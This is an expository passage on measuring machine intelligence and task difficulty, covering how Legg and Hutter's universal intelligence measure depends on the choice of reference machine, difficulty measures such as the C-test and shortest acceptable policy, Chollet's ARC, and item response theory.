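Hibbard showed in 2008 how far a designer can push the weights. Pick any environment, say chess, and any whole number n, say 10. Then build a new reference machine out of an ordinary one with three rules:

- The program "1" runs chess.
- A program that starts with between 1 and 10 zeros and then a 1 never finishes.
- After 11 zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would.

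The new machine is still universal, because it can run any program if 11 zeros are put in front of it. The shortest program for chess is now one digit long, so chess has a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs at least 11 more digits than before, which divides its weight by at least 2,048. Those weights added up to at most 1 on the ordinary machine, so they add up to at most 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, on the new one. (Hibbard's proof uses a looser limit of 1/1,024.) An agent's score is therefore half of its result at chess, plus at most 0.0005 for everything else it can do.

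If Deep Blue earns a reward of 0.9 at chess, its overall score is at least 0.45. A versatile learner that earns 0.2 at chess can't score more than 0.1005 overall, however well it does on other tasks. This reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking, which puts Deep Blue below a simple but general learner. With n = 20, all the tasks other than chess would together have less than a millionth of the weight.

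The invariance theorem holds for this machine too. Most complexities rise by 11 bits, but the complexity of chess falls by nearly the whole length of its old program, and the constant c is large enough to cover this drop.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter extend the criticism to AIXI, which is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible. It is only if the agent and the test use the same reference machine.

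Take any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pressing the same button. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a large weight to one special environment. As long as the agent keeps to the policy, this environment behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments. As soon as the agent does anything else, it goes to hell and gets no reward ever again. The ordinary mixture keeps only a small weight, ε times that of the special environment. Leike and Hutter call the resulting set of weights the dogmatic prior. (A prior is a set of probabilities that an agent starts with, before it has seen any evidence.)

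Suppose that ε is 0.01 and AIXI uses these weights to decide what to do. If it tries another button, it gets nothing in the special environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, which has only about 1% of the total weight. Trying another button is therefore worth less than 0.01, so AIXI will keep pressing the usual button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It also never gets evidence that the threat is empty, because the special environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations while it obeys.

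The damage can be severe even in easy tasks. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s and gets a reward for each correct digit. A policy that gets only every third digit right earns an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with a dogmatic prior built around that policy earns the same, which is less than an agent would earn on average by guessing at random.

Corollary 13 shows that, for a test with any fixed reference machine, there is a dogmatic prior that brings AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The proof picks a computable policy that scores very badly on the test, then uses a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for long enough to score almost as badly.

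In Corollary 14, AIXI stays fixed and the designer rigs the test. The proof uses an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to heaven or to hell. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, an agent that chooses heaven scores more than 0.999 and an agent that chooses hell scores less than 0.001. A designer who knows AIXI's first action can make that action lead to hell. AIXI then scores almost 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1. Hibbard had already sketched a similar trap, an environment that contains a table of AIXI's early moves and gives no reward for them.

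Under Corollary 15, any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within ε of the highest possible score on some machine. That highest score may itself be low, because the dogmatic prior doesn't add any reward for obedience. But a designer could easily raise it by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that gives the full reward as long as the agent does nothing.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, and someone could argue that a sensible designer would never choose one. But it is unclear whether anyone can define "natural" without simply choosing a favourite machine.

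### Small machines and short translators

Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, for example by limiting the number of internal states and symbols. They expect switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents that can handle many kinds of environment. They also report that the ranking of their simple example agents did not depend much on which natural machine they chose. But counting states and symbols assumes a particular style of machine, and a limit on size would still leave many machines to choose from.

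A related idea is to accept a machine only if the translators between it and some standard machine are short in both directions. Leike and Hutter worked out upper limits on the length of the translators for their own rigged machines. The table includes a second machine, which they built for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Every program on that machine begins with m extra digits, which scramble the agent's actions so that all policies get the same score, much as in the no-free-lunch results.

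| Rigged machine | Bits needed to run it on the standard machine | Bits needed to run the standard machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | Shortest programs for the standard machine, the policy and ε, plus a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| All policies equal | Shortest programs for the standard machine and m, plus a constant | m |

For ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine can run any program for the standard machine with only 10 extra bits. The translator in the other direction is longer, but if the favoured policy is as simple as doing nothing, most of it describes the standard machine. A limit on translator length would have to be very tight to exclude the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter's main objection is that someone still has to choose the standard machine.

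*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone settle on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. People could still write programs in the languages they like and translate them. This would be convenient, and everyone would compute the same scores. But the scores would be objective only in the sense that people agreed on the machine, and some of the rankings would be different if they had settled on another one.

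### The search for a natural machine

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* is the most serious attempt to find out which machines are natural. Its example of a bad machine again has a one-digit program for an irregular string, here the result of a million coin tosses. The machine prints the string when given "0" and runs an ordinary machine after a "1". A random program therefore prints the string with a probability of more than 1/2, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine.

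Müller noticed that the bad machine needs only one extra digit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate the bad one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. If so, we could imagine a walk in which each random digit turns the current machine into another that it can imitate. Over a long walk, natural machines should come up often and unnatural ones rarely. The share of time spent at each machine would then measure how natural it is, so nobody would have to choose a reference machine.

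Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. One can line up universal machines so that each one almost always turns into the next, and a walk that enters this line may never come back. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

Müller also expects other methods to fail, because any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into an ambiguity in how strings are assigned to things. Strings are only names, and we could rename everything, for instance by swapping the string for chess with the string for a patternless environment. A machine that looked natural under the old names may look bizarre under the new ones. Both sets of names are mathematically equivalent, so we can't identify the natural machine by mathematics alone.

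Recent work hasn't found a way around the arbitrary choice of reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same kind of weights for an agent's beliefs, and openly admits that they replace an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the possible averages are exactly the sets of probabilities that single universal machines produce. An average needs weights for the machines, and choosing those weights amounts to choosing a machine.

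However, Young's averages can be updated with data. Machines that predicted the data well get more weight, and the average extra error shrinks towards zero as the data grow. This would work for an intelligence score if people agreed on which data represent the world. It is close to Hibbard's suggestion of basing the weights on the world people live in, and it means choosing the data instead of the machine.

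### The universe as the machine

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. This would deal with Müller's renaming problem, because a device that shuffled the names of everything would have to store the shuffling, which takes up space. A machine with a million random digits built in would also need extra space to store them.

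This is the only proposal here that bases the weights on something outside mathematics and human agreement. Özkural admits a practical drawback, which is that physicists don't yet have a complete description of computation at the universe's lowest level. For everyday problems, the calculations would also need a good deal of prior information to be feasible.

The proposal also doesn't remove all choices. Özkural lists six alternatives to volume, which use the energy or the action (energy multiplied by time) needed to run the device, to build it, or both. Physics doesn't settle which of the seven a measure of complexity should use. The weights also depend on a number λ, which sets how quickly they fall as volume increases. Özkural calls λ = 1 unbiased but adds that a smaller value may be better for physical reasons. If two devices differ by 10 units of volume, the smaller one gets about 22,000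 times as much weight with λ = 1, but only about 1.1 times as much with λ = 0.01.

### Legg and Veness's sampled test

Experiments can partly answer whether ordinary, unrigged reference machines disagree much. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the formula into a test that computers can run. Its reference machine is BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction that produces random symbols. The test draws programs at random, uses each one as an environment and averages the rewards an agent collects. Short programs are drawn more often, so the test needs no separate weights.

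Some programs never finish, so the test drops any that need more than 1,000 steps of computation in a turn. Rewards range from −100 to +100, and the first digit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of its rewards. An agent that acts at random therefore scores 0 on average.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random presses buttons at random. Freq keeps track of which action has given the highest average reward and ignores its observations. Q(0) and Q(λ) are standard methods of learning by trial and error, and HLQ(λ) is a version that adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation to AIXI. In each test, they ran every agent on 10,000 sampled programs except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing power.

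With 100,000 turns per program, the agents scored in the expected order, from lowest to highest: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. With fewer turns, all the scores fell, and MC-AIXI lost its top place because it learns slowly. The other agents kept their order. The top of the ranking therefore depended on how many turns the designers allowed.

The choice of machine seemed to matter less. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarged the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and gave the programs more computing time. The results were broadly the same, although agents took longer to learn with more symbols.

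This is some evidence that the rigged machines exaggerate the problem. But all the variants are closely related to one language, and Legg and Veness call their result "one data point". They expect a machine like the programming language Lisp to favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog to favour environments with logical rules. The choice of agents also made the test easy to pass. Q(λ), for example, includes Q(0) as a special case, so it would be surprising if Q(0) scored higher on any reasonable machine. A harder test would compare agents with different strengths, such as one good with lists and one good with logic.

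Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, object to sampling for other reasons. Random draws rarely produce a complex environment, and the programs may not resemble any real problem. Developers also can't tell from a low score on such programs what to improve. Legg and Veness had noticed some of this when they found programs of fewer than 5 symbols dull and many of around 30 symbols incomprehensible.

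Pereyda and Holder instead place existing tests in a space according to how complex and how different they are, and score a system by the volume it covers. Near-copies of one test therefore add less to the score than they would if every test had equal weight. But people still have to choose the tests and the baseline system used to measure complexity. Pereyda and Holder warn that a bad choice of baseline could make the results highly inaccurate.

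### Whether dependence on the machine is a fault

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) suggests that there may be many kinds of intelligence, and that the choice of reference machine lets a designer specify which kind the score measures. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can pick a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. On this view, Hibbard's chess machine is a good way to measure chess intelligence, but it is misleading to call the result general intelligence.

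This makes sense if people report the machine along with the score. But the score then no longer measures general intelligence without qualification, as Legg and Hutter's definition was meant to do. Reporting the machine also doesn't help someone who wants a general score and has to choose between two machines that both look reasonable.

Alexander and Hutter offer one principle for that decision. They allow negative rewards, so every environment has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped, and they recommend machines on which each environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image. On such a machine, any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, because its score in each environment cancels its score in the mirror image. This rules out some bad machines, such as one that gives most of its weight to an environment where every agent wins.

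It still doesn't rule out the chess machine. Alexander and Hutter's proof shows how to make any universal machine symmetric, by adding a first digit that determines whether the rewards are reversed. If we do this to Hibbard's machine, chess and reversed chess, where the agent is rewarded for losing, each get a quarter of the weight. Deep Blue would drop to about 0, since it plays to win in both. But a program that checks which result is rewarded, and then plays expertly for that result, would score close to 0.5 even if it could do nothing else.

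## Defining difficulty from the task and its solutions

A reference machine settles how much each environment counts towards a universal intelligence score. It doesn't settle how hard the environment is, which is what Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras want from their oracle. They ask for an "objective unbiased measure of difficulty for every problem" and say little more about it, but the way they use it implies four requirements:

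- The oracle must have an answer for every task.
- The answer must be the same for every test taker.
- The answer must not depend on the language in which someone describes the task or its solution.
- The numbers must form a meaningful scale, because the score adds them up. It isn't enough to know that chess is harder than noughts and crosses. The oracle has to say how much harder.

Nobody has such an oracle, but several researchers have tried to calculate difficulty from a task and its possible solutions, without first looking at who passes.

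### Complex tasks that are easy

Legg and Hutter describe a task that is complex but easy. The agent's actions and observations are related in many ways, so any program for the environment is long. But the agent gets the full reward whatever it does, even if it does nothing, so it succeeds although it will probably never learn to predict what it will see next. Legg and Hutter therefore suggest calling a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex.

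They still weight environments by complexity because the weights are meant to reward the use of Occam's razor. The razor is a way of choosing between hypotheses about how the whole environment works, including the parts that don't affect the reward, so the complexity of the best solution doesn't matter for this purpose.

Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras read the weights as difficulties, which reverses the scale. The simplest environments have the largest weights, so they would count as the hardest.

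### The C-test

In the late 1990s, the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague built the C-test, whose difficulty levels come from a calculation. It looks like part of an ordinary IQ test, in which the test taker continues a series of letters. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives three examples.

| Difficulty | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
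| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

In the easiest series, each letter comes three places after the one before. The level 12 series alternates between two sequences, one that runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forward two places at a time (a, c, e, g).

The difficulty levels come from a version of Kolmogorov complexity that the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised, which also counts computing time:

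Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits + log₂ of the number of steps p takes), over all programs p that produce x

If a 10-bit program produces a series in 1,024 steps, its total is 10 + 10 = 20. If a 15-bit program produces the same series in 8 steps, its total is 15 + 3 = 18, so the series has a Kt of at most 18.

The logarithm makes sense if difficulty means the effort of searching for the program. There are about 2^L programs of length L, and running each for S steps takes 2^L × S steps, the logarithm of which is L + log₂ S. Each extra point of difficulty therefore doubles the search, so a series at level 14 takes roughly 32 times as much searching as one at level 9.

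Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, Kt can be calculated. Once someone has found a program with a total of 18, only programs that are shorter than 18 bits and finish in fewer than 2^18 steps (about 262,000) could have a lower total, and a computer can try them all.

The designers also kept only series whose shortest pattern had no alternative of similar complexity, so that each series had only one sensible continuation. This made the choice of reference machine matter less, since a small change in program lengths wouldn't make another answer the simplest. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say this reduced both problems as far as possible without completely solving them.

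*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) reports that people's success on the test fell as the calculated difficulty rose, and that hardly anyone solved the hardest series. Their results also correlated with their scores on an IQ test. These findings are encouraging because nobody had adjusted the difficulty levels to fit human results. But the experiments were preliminary and covered only one kind of puzzle.

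Hernández-Orallo and Dowe no longer consider the C-test a test of intelligence in general. Dowe and another colleague had shown that a fairly simple program specialised for the purpose could do reasonably well on typical IQ tests. The C-test also requires no planning, because nothing the test taker does changes what comes next.

Another drawback is the amount of computation required. Legg and Veness pointed out that computing the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test had required running more than 2 trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, replies that the designer has to do this only once, before the test. He argues that it is better to use a lot of computing time on a few good questions than to give the test taker thousands of useless ones.

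### The shortest policy that does well enough

The program that generates a letter series can also continue it, so the task and its solution have the same complexity. In a maze or a game, the two can be very different. Hernández-Orallo argues that the solution is what makes a problem hard, and generalises the C-test accordingly:

difficulty of task μ = length of the shortest policy whose average result on μ is at least 1 − ε

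Results run from 0 to 1, and ε is a tolerance that the designer sets. When ε is 0.1, a policy is acceptable if its average result is at least 0.9. Without a tolerance, a single mistake would disqualify a very good policy, and the definition would measure the complexity of perfect play.

Under this definition, Legg and Hutter's intricate environment is very easy, because the shortest possible policy is acceptable. A task that everyone always fails has no acceptable policy, so Hernández-Orallo gives it infinite difficulty. Every task therefore has a difficulty once someone has chosen the tolerance.

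That choice can matter a lot. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) discusses a test that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. The animal sees two boards with different numbers of dots, and in one version it must choose the board with fewer. A computer can do this by counting the dots, or by picking random points on each board and choosing the board where fewer of them land on a dot. The second method is less reliable because a few large dots can cover more of the board than many small ones.

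| Random points per board | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% |
| 10 | 74.6% |
| 50 | 84.95% |
| 100 | 86.75% |

If half the choices have to be right, always choosing the left board is enough, and the task is trivial. Many animal studies require 80%, which the computer can achieve by checking 50 random points, without any counting. If the pass mark is close to 100%, it needs a better method and probably a longer program. Hernández-Orallo considers the exact tolerance unimportant, because a designer can always rescale a task's results to fit a fixed pass mark. But the designer then has to choose the rescaling, which is equivalent to choosing the tolerance.

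### Why each policy fails above its own length

By this definition, a policy fails every task whose difficulty is greater than the policy's length. For example, if an 80-bit policy is acceptable for a task, the shortest acceptable policy is at most 80 bits long, so the task's difficulty is at most 80.

This limits a system's response curve, the plot of its success rate against task difficulty. If success means an acceptable average result, the curve of an 80-bit policy is zero at every level above 80. It is at most 1 at each level up to 80, so the area under the curve is at most 80. A designer can therefore add up a system's success rates over infinitely many levels of difficulty with equal weights and get a finite total, whereas Legg and Hutter had to use shrinking weights. For the same reason, the area of solved problems doesn't have to be infinite, contrary to what Garrido Merchán and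 Lumbreras say, provided that the success rate at each level is an average over the tasks at that level.

The limit is only an upper limit. Adding a million useless bits to a program that does nothing would raise its limit by a million without improving its results.

A bigger problem is that judging difficulty by a solution's length alone makes some laborious tasks look easy. A program that solves sudokus by trying every combination of digits is short but may need an enormous amount of time. Many games can be solved the same way, by a policy that contains the rules and tries every possible line of play. This helps explain why Hernández-Orallo treats the complexity of an environment as a rough upper limit on its difficulty.

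He therefore also considers adding log₂ of the number of computing steps to the length, as in the C-test. But then the proof no longer works, because a very short policy can pass tasks of any difficulty if it runs for long enough. The designer has to cap the number of steps to restore the limit. With a cap of about a million steps (2^20), a policy can pass tasks at most 20 levels above its own length.

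Difficulty also depends on how many attempts the test allows. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, the agent has to write out a long text that never changes, and it sees the correct text only after each attempt. If there is one attempt, an acceptable policy has to contain the whole text in compressed form, but if there are many, a very short program can copy the correct text shown after the previous attempt.

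If the number of attempts is unlimited, the length of the shortest policy hardly measures difficulty. A program of fixed length can go through all policies, try each one as often as necessary and keep the best. It will eventually do well on any task that has an acceptable policy, so no solvable task can have a difficulty greater than the length of this program. Hernández-Orallo prefers a version that counts computing steps and limits the number of attempts.

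The definition also rates tasks as harder when they require a lot of stored knowledge. Any program that translates English into Spanish has to contain a large vocabulary, so even the shortest one is long. Translation therefore counts as much harder than many logic puzzles, although bilingual people often find it easier. Hernández-Orallo is measuring how hard it is to find a policy, not how hard it is to carry one out. He suggests that a test could stop at a difficulty of 200, far below that of translation, because searching all 200-bit policies without prior knowledge would be a real challenge.

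### Two choices an oracle would leave open

Suppose an oracle did give everyone the true difficulty of every task. Hernández-Orallo breaks an aggregate score down in a way that shows what the designer would still have to decide:

score = sum over all levels of difficulty of (weight of the level × average result on the tasks at that level)

Even if the oracle sorted the tasks into levels by difficulty, someone would still have to choose the weight of each level and how much each task counts in its level's average.

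The weights given to the difficulty levels can easily decide a ranking. Suppose that, of four levels, System A solves every task at the two easier ones and none at the two harder ones, so its response curve is (1, 1, 0, 0). System B solves half the tasks at every level, so its curve is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both curves have an area of 2, so the systems tie if the levels have equal weight, but B ranks higher if the two harder levels have more weight than the two easier ones.

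| Weights of levels 1 to 4 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 5 |

Someone who needs reliable help with simple jobs would prefer A, and someone who wants at least a chance of solving hard problems would prefer B. Hernández-Orallo draws two similar curves and says the choice depends on what the evaluator is interested in. The C-test also leaves this choice to the designer, who sets the exponent e in its formula. The formula multiplies the success rate at level h by h^e. If e is 0, all levels count equally, and if e is 1, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

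His own intuition is that hard problems should count at least as much as easy ones. If we measure difficulty by complexity, Legg and Hutter's score gives more weight to easy problems, and how much more can depend on how programs are encoded. Suppose programs consist of 4-bit symbols, one of which marks the end of the program. Each extra symbol then reduces the weight of a difficulty level by about 6%. With 12-bit symbols, each one reduces it by only about 0.02%, and all levels up to 1,000 bits count almost equally.

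Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a master's thesis about groups of AI agents, defends giving all problems equal weight on practical grounds. If hard problems carry more weight and the agents know the weights, they can tell which problems are hard. Halmes thinks a good test should leave them to find this out themselves.

The scale of difficulty, like the weights, can affect a ranking. Halmes notes that if a set of numbers puts tasks in the right order of difficulty, so do their squares, logarithms or exponentials. Suppose there is one task at each of four levels, and one system solves the tasks at levels 1, 2 and 3 while another solves only the task at level 4. If we add up the levels, as Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras's integral does with its areas, the first system wins by 6 to 4. But each level doubles the search effort. If we add up the effort instead,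 the tasks are worth 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the second system wins by 16 to 14. Both scales put the tasks in the same order, so an oracle that only ranked tasks by difficulty would not determine which system scores higher.

The designer also has to choose the tasks within each level. If a level consists of mazes and letter series, a system that solves every maze and no series scores 50% when the two count equally, and 80% when mazes carry four-fifths of the weight. The C-test drew its series at random, with equal probability. This doesn't work for all possible tasks, because infinitely many can have the same difficulty. For example, adding any amount of irrelevant scenery to a maze doesn't change the shortest way of solving it.

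Hernández-Orallo suggests weighting the tasks within a difficulty level by simplicity, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1. This makes the measure depend on the reference machine again, but less strongly. Tasks that nobody can fail are at the bottom of the difficulty scale and tasks that nobody can pass are at infinity, so neither kind takes weight from the interesting tasks in between.

These two choices may help explain Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras's unexplained remark that a score would be biased even with an objective oracle. Their formula counts each solved problem in proportion to its difficulty. Even if the difficulties were objective, people would still have decided that a problem twice as hard should count twice as much.

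### Whether one number can suit every solver

Halmes argues that a valid measure of difficulty has to be specific to an agent. In the thesis's simulations, an agent with ability α faces a yes-or-no problem with difficulty λ, and its chance of getting it right is:

1/2 + 1 / (1 + e^(2λ/α))

The chance that an agent gets a problem right is 100% for a problem of no difficulty and falls towards 50%, the result of pure guessing, as difficulty rises. An agent with an ability of 5 gets problems with difficulties of 3, 5 and 6 right 73%, 62% and 58% of the time, so these success rates rank the problems correctly by difficulty.

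Halmes then puts 12 such agents in a group that has to work on all three problems at once and decides each answer by majority vote. Nine agents specialize in the hardest problem and three in the middle one, which triples each agent's ability on the problem it specializes in. The group now gets the easiest problem right 83.9% of the time, the middle one 85.25% and the hardest 87%. The order of the success rates has reversed, although the difficulties haven't changed.

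The group's results also depend on how many agents work on each problem, but the reversal happens for a single specialist too. By the formula, a single specialist gets the hardest problem right 81% of the time and the easiest 73%. Halmes built this into the simulation by tripling the specialists' ability, so it isn't evidence about real solvers. But real cases are easy to find. A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers but can't recognise a face, while most people recognise faces easily and struggle with the multiplication.

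No single number per task can measure how hard the task is for each of these solvers. Multiplication would need a higher number than recognizing faces for people, but a lower one for calculators. Even an oracle that knew everything could not assign a number that was right for both. So if "difficulty" means how hard a task is for a solver, two of the requirements conflict, because a task's difficulty can't be the same for every solver and also correct for each.

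Defining difficulty as the length of the shortest acceptable policy avoids this conflict. That length depends on the task, the pass mark, the number of attempts and the language used to write policies, but not on who is taking the test. Halmes grants in a footnote that a similar measure, based on Kolmogorov complexity, might become the accepted definition of difficulty for intelligence tests.

Difficulty defined this way measures how much information any solution has to contain, so we can no longer use it to predict what a particular solver will find hard. It still sets a limit for every solver that we can describe as a program, since none of them can pass a task whose difficulty exceeds the program's own length. Below that limit, a solver can easily fail a task at level 20 and pass one at level 60.

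Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras give up on measuring difficulty because a problem may be harder for one system than for another. This is a good reason to give up on a single number for how hard a problem is for every system, but not on the length of the shortest solution. That measure has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the language used to write the solution.

Tests consist of individual questions, but the length of the shortest policy is a poor measure of how hard a single question is. Most people find 1252/626 harder than 6/3, but the answer to both is 2. If either is the only question on the test, the shortest acceptable policy is "answer 2", so the two are equally easy by this measure. Hernández-Orallo concludes that a question has a difficulty only relative to a wider task, such as division in general.

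To measure it, he starts with a very low pass mark for the wider task and raises it step by step, each time finding the simplest acceptable policy, judged by its length and computing steps. The difficulty of a question is the complexity of the first of these policies that gets it right. In a test of letter series, a simple policy that handles only regular steps through the alphabet gets "aaaaaaa" right, but continuing "aacaeag" takes a more complex one. Questions unlike the rest of the test are rated hard, because a policy can do well overall without covering them. The same question can therefore have a different difficulty in another test.

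### What a search can establish

No program can compute the length of the shortest acceptable policy for every task, even when the language, pass mark and number of attempts are fixed, just as no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finding a 500-bit policy that passes shows only that the difficulty is at most 500 bits, because some shorter programs run for so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever do anything useful.

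An upper limit can be far above a task's true difficulty. The animals' test seems to require counting until someone thinks of comparing how much of each board the dots cover. Someone who found only the counting program would overestimate the difficulty of reaching 80%. If the upper limits for two tasks are 500 and 300, we can't be sure which task is harder.

Counting computing steps makes the search finite, as it does for Kt. Levin also described an efficient way to search. It runs all programs in rounds, giving each program half as much computing time for every extra bit of length and doubling the total time from one round to the next. This way, it can find both short, slow programs and long, fast ones. If the solution has a combined length and time of 40, the search takes about 2^40 steps, or a trillion, which a modern computer can manage. At 200, the level at which Hernández-Orallo suggests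 a test could stop, it would take more than 10^60 steps.

If a task involves chance, the search also has to run each promising policy many times, because a bad policy can succeed by luck. Hernández-Orallo adds a term for the number of repetitions needed to reach the designer's chosen level of confidence that a policy is acceptable. Given these choices, a designer can calculate difficulty nearly exactly for small tasks, but we have only upper limits for most of what people would call intelligent behaviour.

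### Chollet's measure and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, whose measure Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras adapted, drops the requirement that difficulty be the same for everyone. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A program that plays chess well because its developers gave it millions of games has a skill, but it may not be intelligent. Leaving out some technical detail, the measure is:

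intelligence = average over a chosen range of tasks of (value of the skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))

Priors are what the system knows about the task before training, and experience is what it takes in during training. Generalization difficulty is how far the system has to go beyond both. Like Hernández-Orallo, Chollet defines it with program lengths. He starts with the shortest program that reaches the required level of skill. The generalization difficulty is the fraction of that program still missing when the system has its built-in knowledge and the best solution to its training examples.

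Suppose the shortest program is 100 bits long. If a system's priors and training leave 40 of those bits to work out, the generalization difficulty is 0.4. If another system's developers built in all but 5 bits, its generalization difficulty is 0.05. Even if both systems reach the same skill, the second gets much less credit, and its larger priors reduce that credit further because the formula divides by them.

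Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras object that this measure also needs an oracle. They are right that nobody can calculate it in general, because it relies on shortest programs. It also requires a full account of what a system knew beforehand, which we don't have for a human brain. But it doesn't require one true difficulty for each task. Their objection that the set of tasks is infinite applies mainly to their own version, because they replaced Chollet's chosen range of tasks with every task possible in the universe. The measure also involves judgement, since by their own description it includes "the subjective value we place on achieving sufficient skill" at each task.

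Chollet also designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), first released in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by filling in closed shapes or making a mirror image. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Because priors are hard to measure, ARC tries to make them equal. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet expects nearly all people to have from early childhood, such as what an object is, how to count small numbers and how simple shapes work. Vocabulary and schooling should not help. This makes comparisons between people and AI systems fairer, but it ties the test to human knowledge. An intelligent being that didn't see the world as a collection of objects would find the puzzles much harder than people do, even if it learned just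 as efficiently.

An ordinary ARC score also leaves out most of Chollet's formula, because it is just the percentage of puzzles solved. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version, using a very large amount of computing power. OpenAI had trained it on many of the public practice puzzles. By Chollet's definition, such training adds to experience and lowers the generalization difficulty of similar puzzles, so the same percentage would count for less than if the system had never seen an ARC puzzle. The organisers released a harder version in 2025 and a third in 2026, which uses small games without instructions. The third version's scoring takes into account how many actions a player needs, which brings it closer to measuring learning efficiency.

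*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes a "human-agnostic" test based on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference rather than on what people know. Its problems increase in complexity. This approach is close to the idea behind the C-test. It removes the dependence on human priors, but any measure of complexity based on program length still needs a language in which to write the programs.

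The makers of ARC, by contrast, used people to check the difficulty of their puzzles. For the 2025 version, they gave the puzzles to several hundred members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

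## Estimating difficulty from who solves the task

Most test makers measure difficulty by seeing who succeeds, much as the makers of ARC did. They give a task to a reference population (the group of test takers whose results determine the difficulty estimates) and count the failures, which avoids having to search for shortest programs. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) use eight language models as their reference population and define a problem's difficulty as the share of them that get it wrong. They point out that the result depends on which models are in the group. If six of the eight fail, the difficulty is 0.75. If one of the two successful models leaves the group, the difficulty rises to 6/7, or 0.86, even though the problem hasn't changed.

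A high failure rate can also be due to weak test takers rather than a hard task. If 40% of beginners fail one question and 40% of graduates fail another, the second question is presumably harder, even though the failure rates are the same.

### How item response theory works

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that deal with this by estimating test takers' abilities and items' difficulties together from right and wrong answers. (An item is a single question or task.) The simplest member is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

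chance of solving the item = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 88% when ability is two units above. In a simpler form of the formula, the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equals θ − b.

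A common extension gives each item a discrimination, a, which multiplies the difference:

chance of solving the item = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

| Discrimination | One unit below the difficulty | Equal to the difficulty | One unit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

An item's discrimination is how sharply it separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. When discrimination is near zero, the item gives almost no information about ability, because everyone has about the same chance of solving it. For multiple-choice tests, another number can account for lucky guesses.

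At the start, nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 language models answer 2,000 mathematics questions. This gave them 70,000 right or wrong answers and 2,035 unknown numbers, one ability for each model and one difficulty for each question. A computer then searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable. One way to do this is to start with rough abilities, find the difficulties that fit them best, use those difficulties to improve the abilities, and repeat until the numbers settle. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, use a method of this kind that also updates the discriminations in each round.

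The method can't give a finite difficulty for an item that everyone solves, because a lower value always fits slightly better. Statisticians usually prevent this by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely. The estimates for very easy and very hard items therefore depend partly on that assumption.

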